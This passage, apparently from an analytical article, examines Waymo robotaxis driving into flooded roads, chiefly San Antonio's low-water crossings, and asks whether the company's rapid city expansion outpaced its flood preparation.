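In both versions of the new city, the rate per mile is at least ten times that of the old one. Only the share of flooded lanes that the cars entered shows whether they handled flooding worse there. If that share were the same everywhere, the software would have a general weakness that showed up more often in wet cities. If it were much higher in San Antonio, the cars would have been less ready for local conditions, such as low-water crossings.

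Waymo would need to publish the number of flooded lanes its cars met in each city, how many they entered, the speed limits and the software versions. It would also need to count incidents consistently, including those where the car drove out without a tow. Cities' records of closed roads would help too, because good preparation keeps cars away from floods. A company that blocked dangerous crossings might have few encounters with floods and still handle those badly.

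According to IIHS, the federal reporting system requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo supplies its mileage voluntarily. IIHS president David Harkey said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

#### The case that preparation fell behind

Waymo had reason to move quickly. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). Alphabet's division for Waymo and other ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Hong writes that Waymo planned to enter more than 20 additional cities in 2026. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) describes the goal more loosely, as laying the groundwork for service in that many. Waymo had opened ten by the end of October, so it evidently didn't open cities just to meet a number.

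CBS News' *Waymo begins much-anticipated service in South Florida* (2026) reported that Waymo had spent a year training its cars around South Florida, including in heavy rain. When it began service in San Antonio, Waymo said its technology could handle "sudden downpours". In April, Waymo's *Florida’s New Way to Ride* (2026) described preparation specific to each region, including for tropical downpours. None of these accounts mentioned flooded roads, which are a different problem from heavy rain.

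Waymo also said that it tested each new city for "unique local characteristics", according to Just Auto. San Antonio's low-water crossings are a clear example. Driverless operations there began no earlier than November 2025, so Waymo opened to riders before its driverless cars had been through a San Antonio spring, when the area gets some of its heaviest rain. A longer trial might have exposed the problem while trained operators were still on board to brake.

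The incidents in cities Waymo entered earlier are the best evidence against blaming the pace of expansion. Waymo had been in Phoenix for almost five years when its cars got stuck there in September 2025, and in Atlanta for nearly 11 months when the storm of 20 May caught several of its cars. More time in a city clearly didn't solve the problem, so a slower opening in San Antonio might only have delayed the loss until the next bad storm.

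But those earlier incidents also make the expansion harder to defend. Waymo's cars already had trouble with floodwater, and the company expanded to wetter places without fixing it. That seems a more likely explanation than a failure to study San Antonio in particular, though Waymo hasn't published the tests that would show which is right.

After the recall, Waymo held San Antonio back but moved faster elsewhere. It had taken about three months to go from announcing driverless operations in San Antonio to carrying the first public riders there. In Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it took 55 days. San Diego and Denver are fairly dry, but Tampa gets about 50 inches of rain a year, much of it from summer thunderstorms. Waymo opened there on 1 September, near the peak of hurricane season, with no published final remedy for the flood recall.
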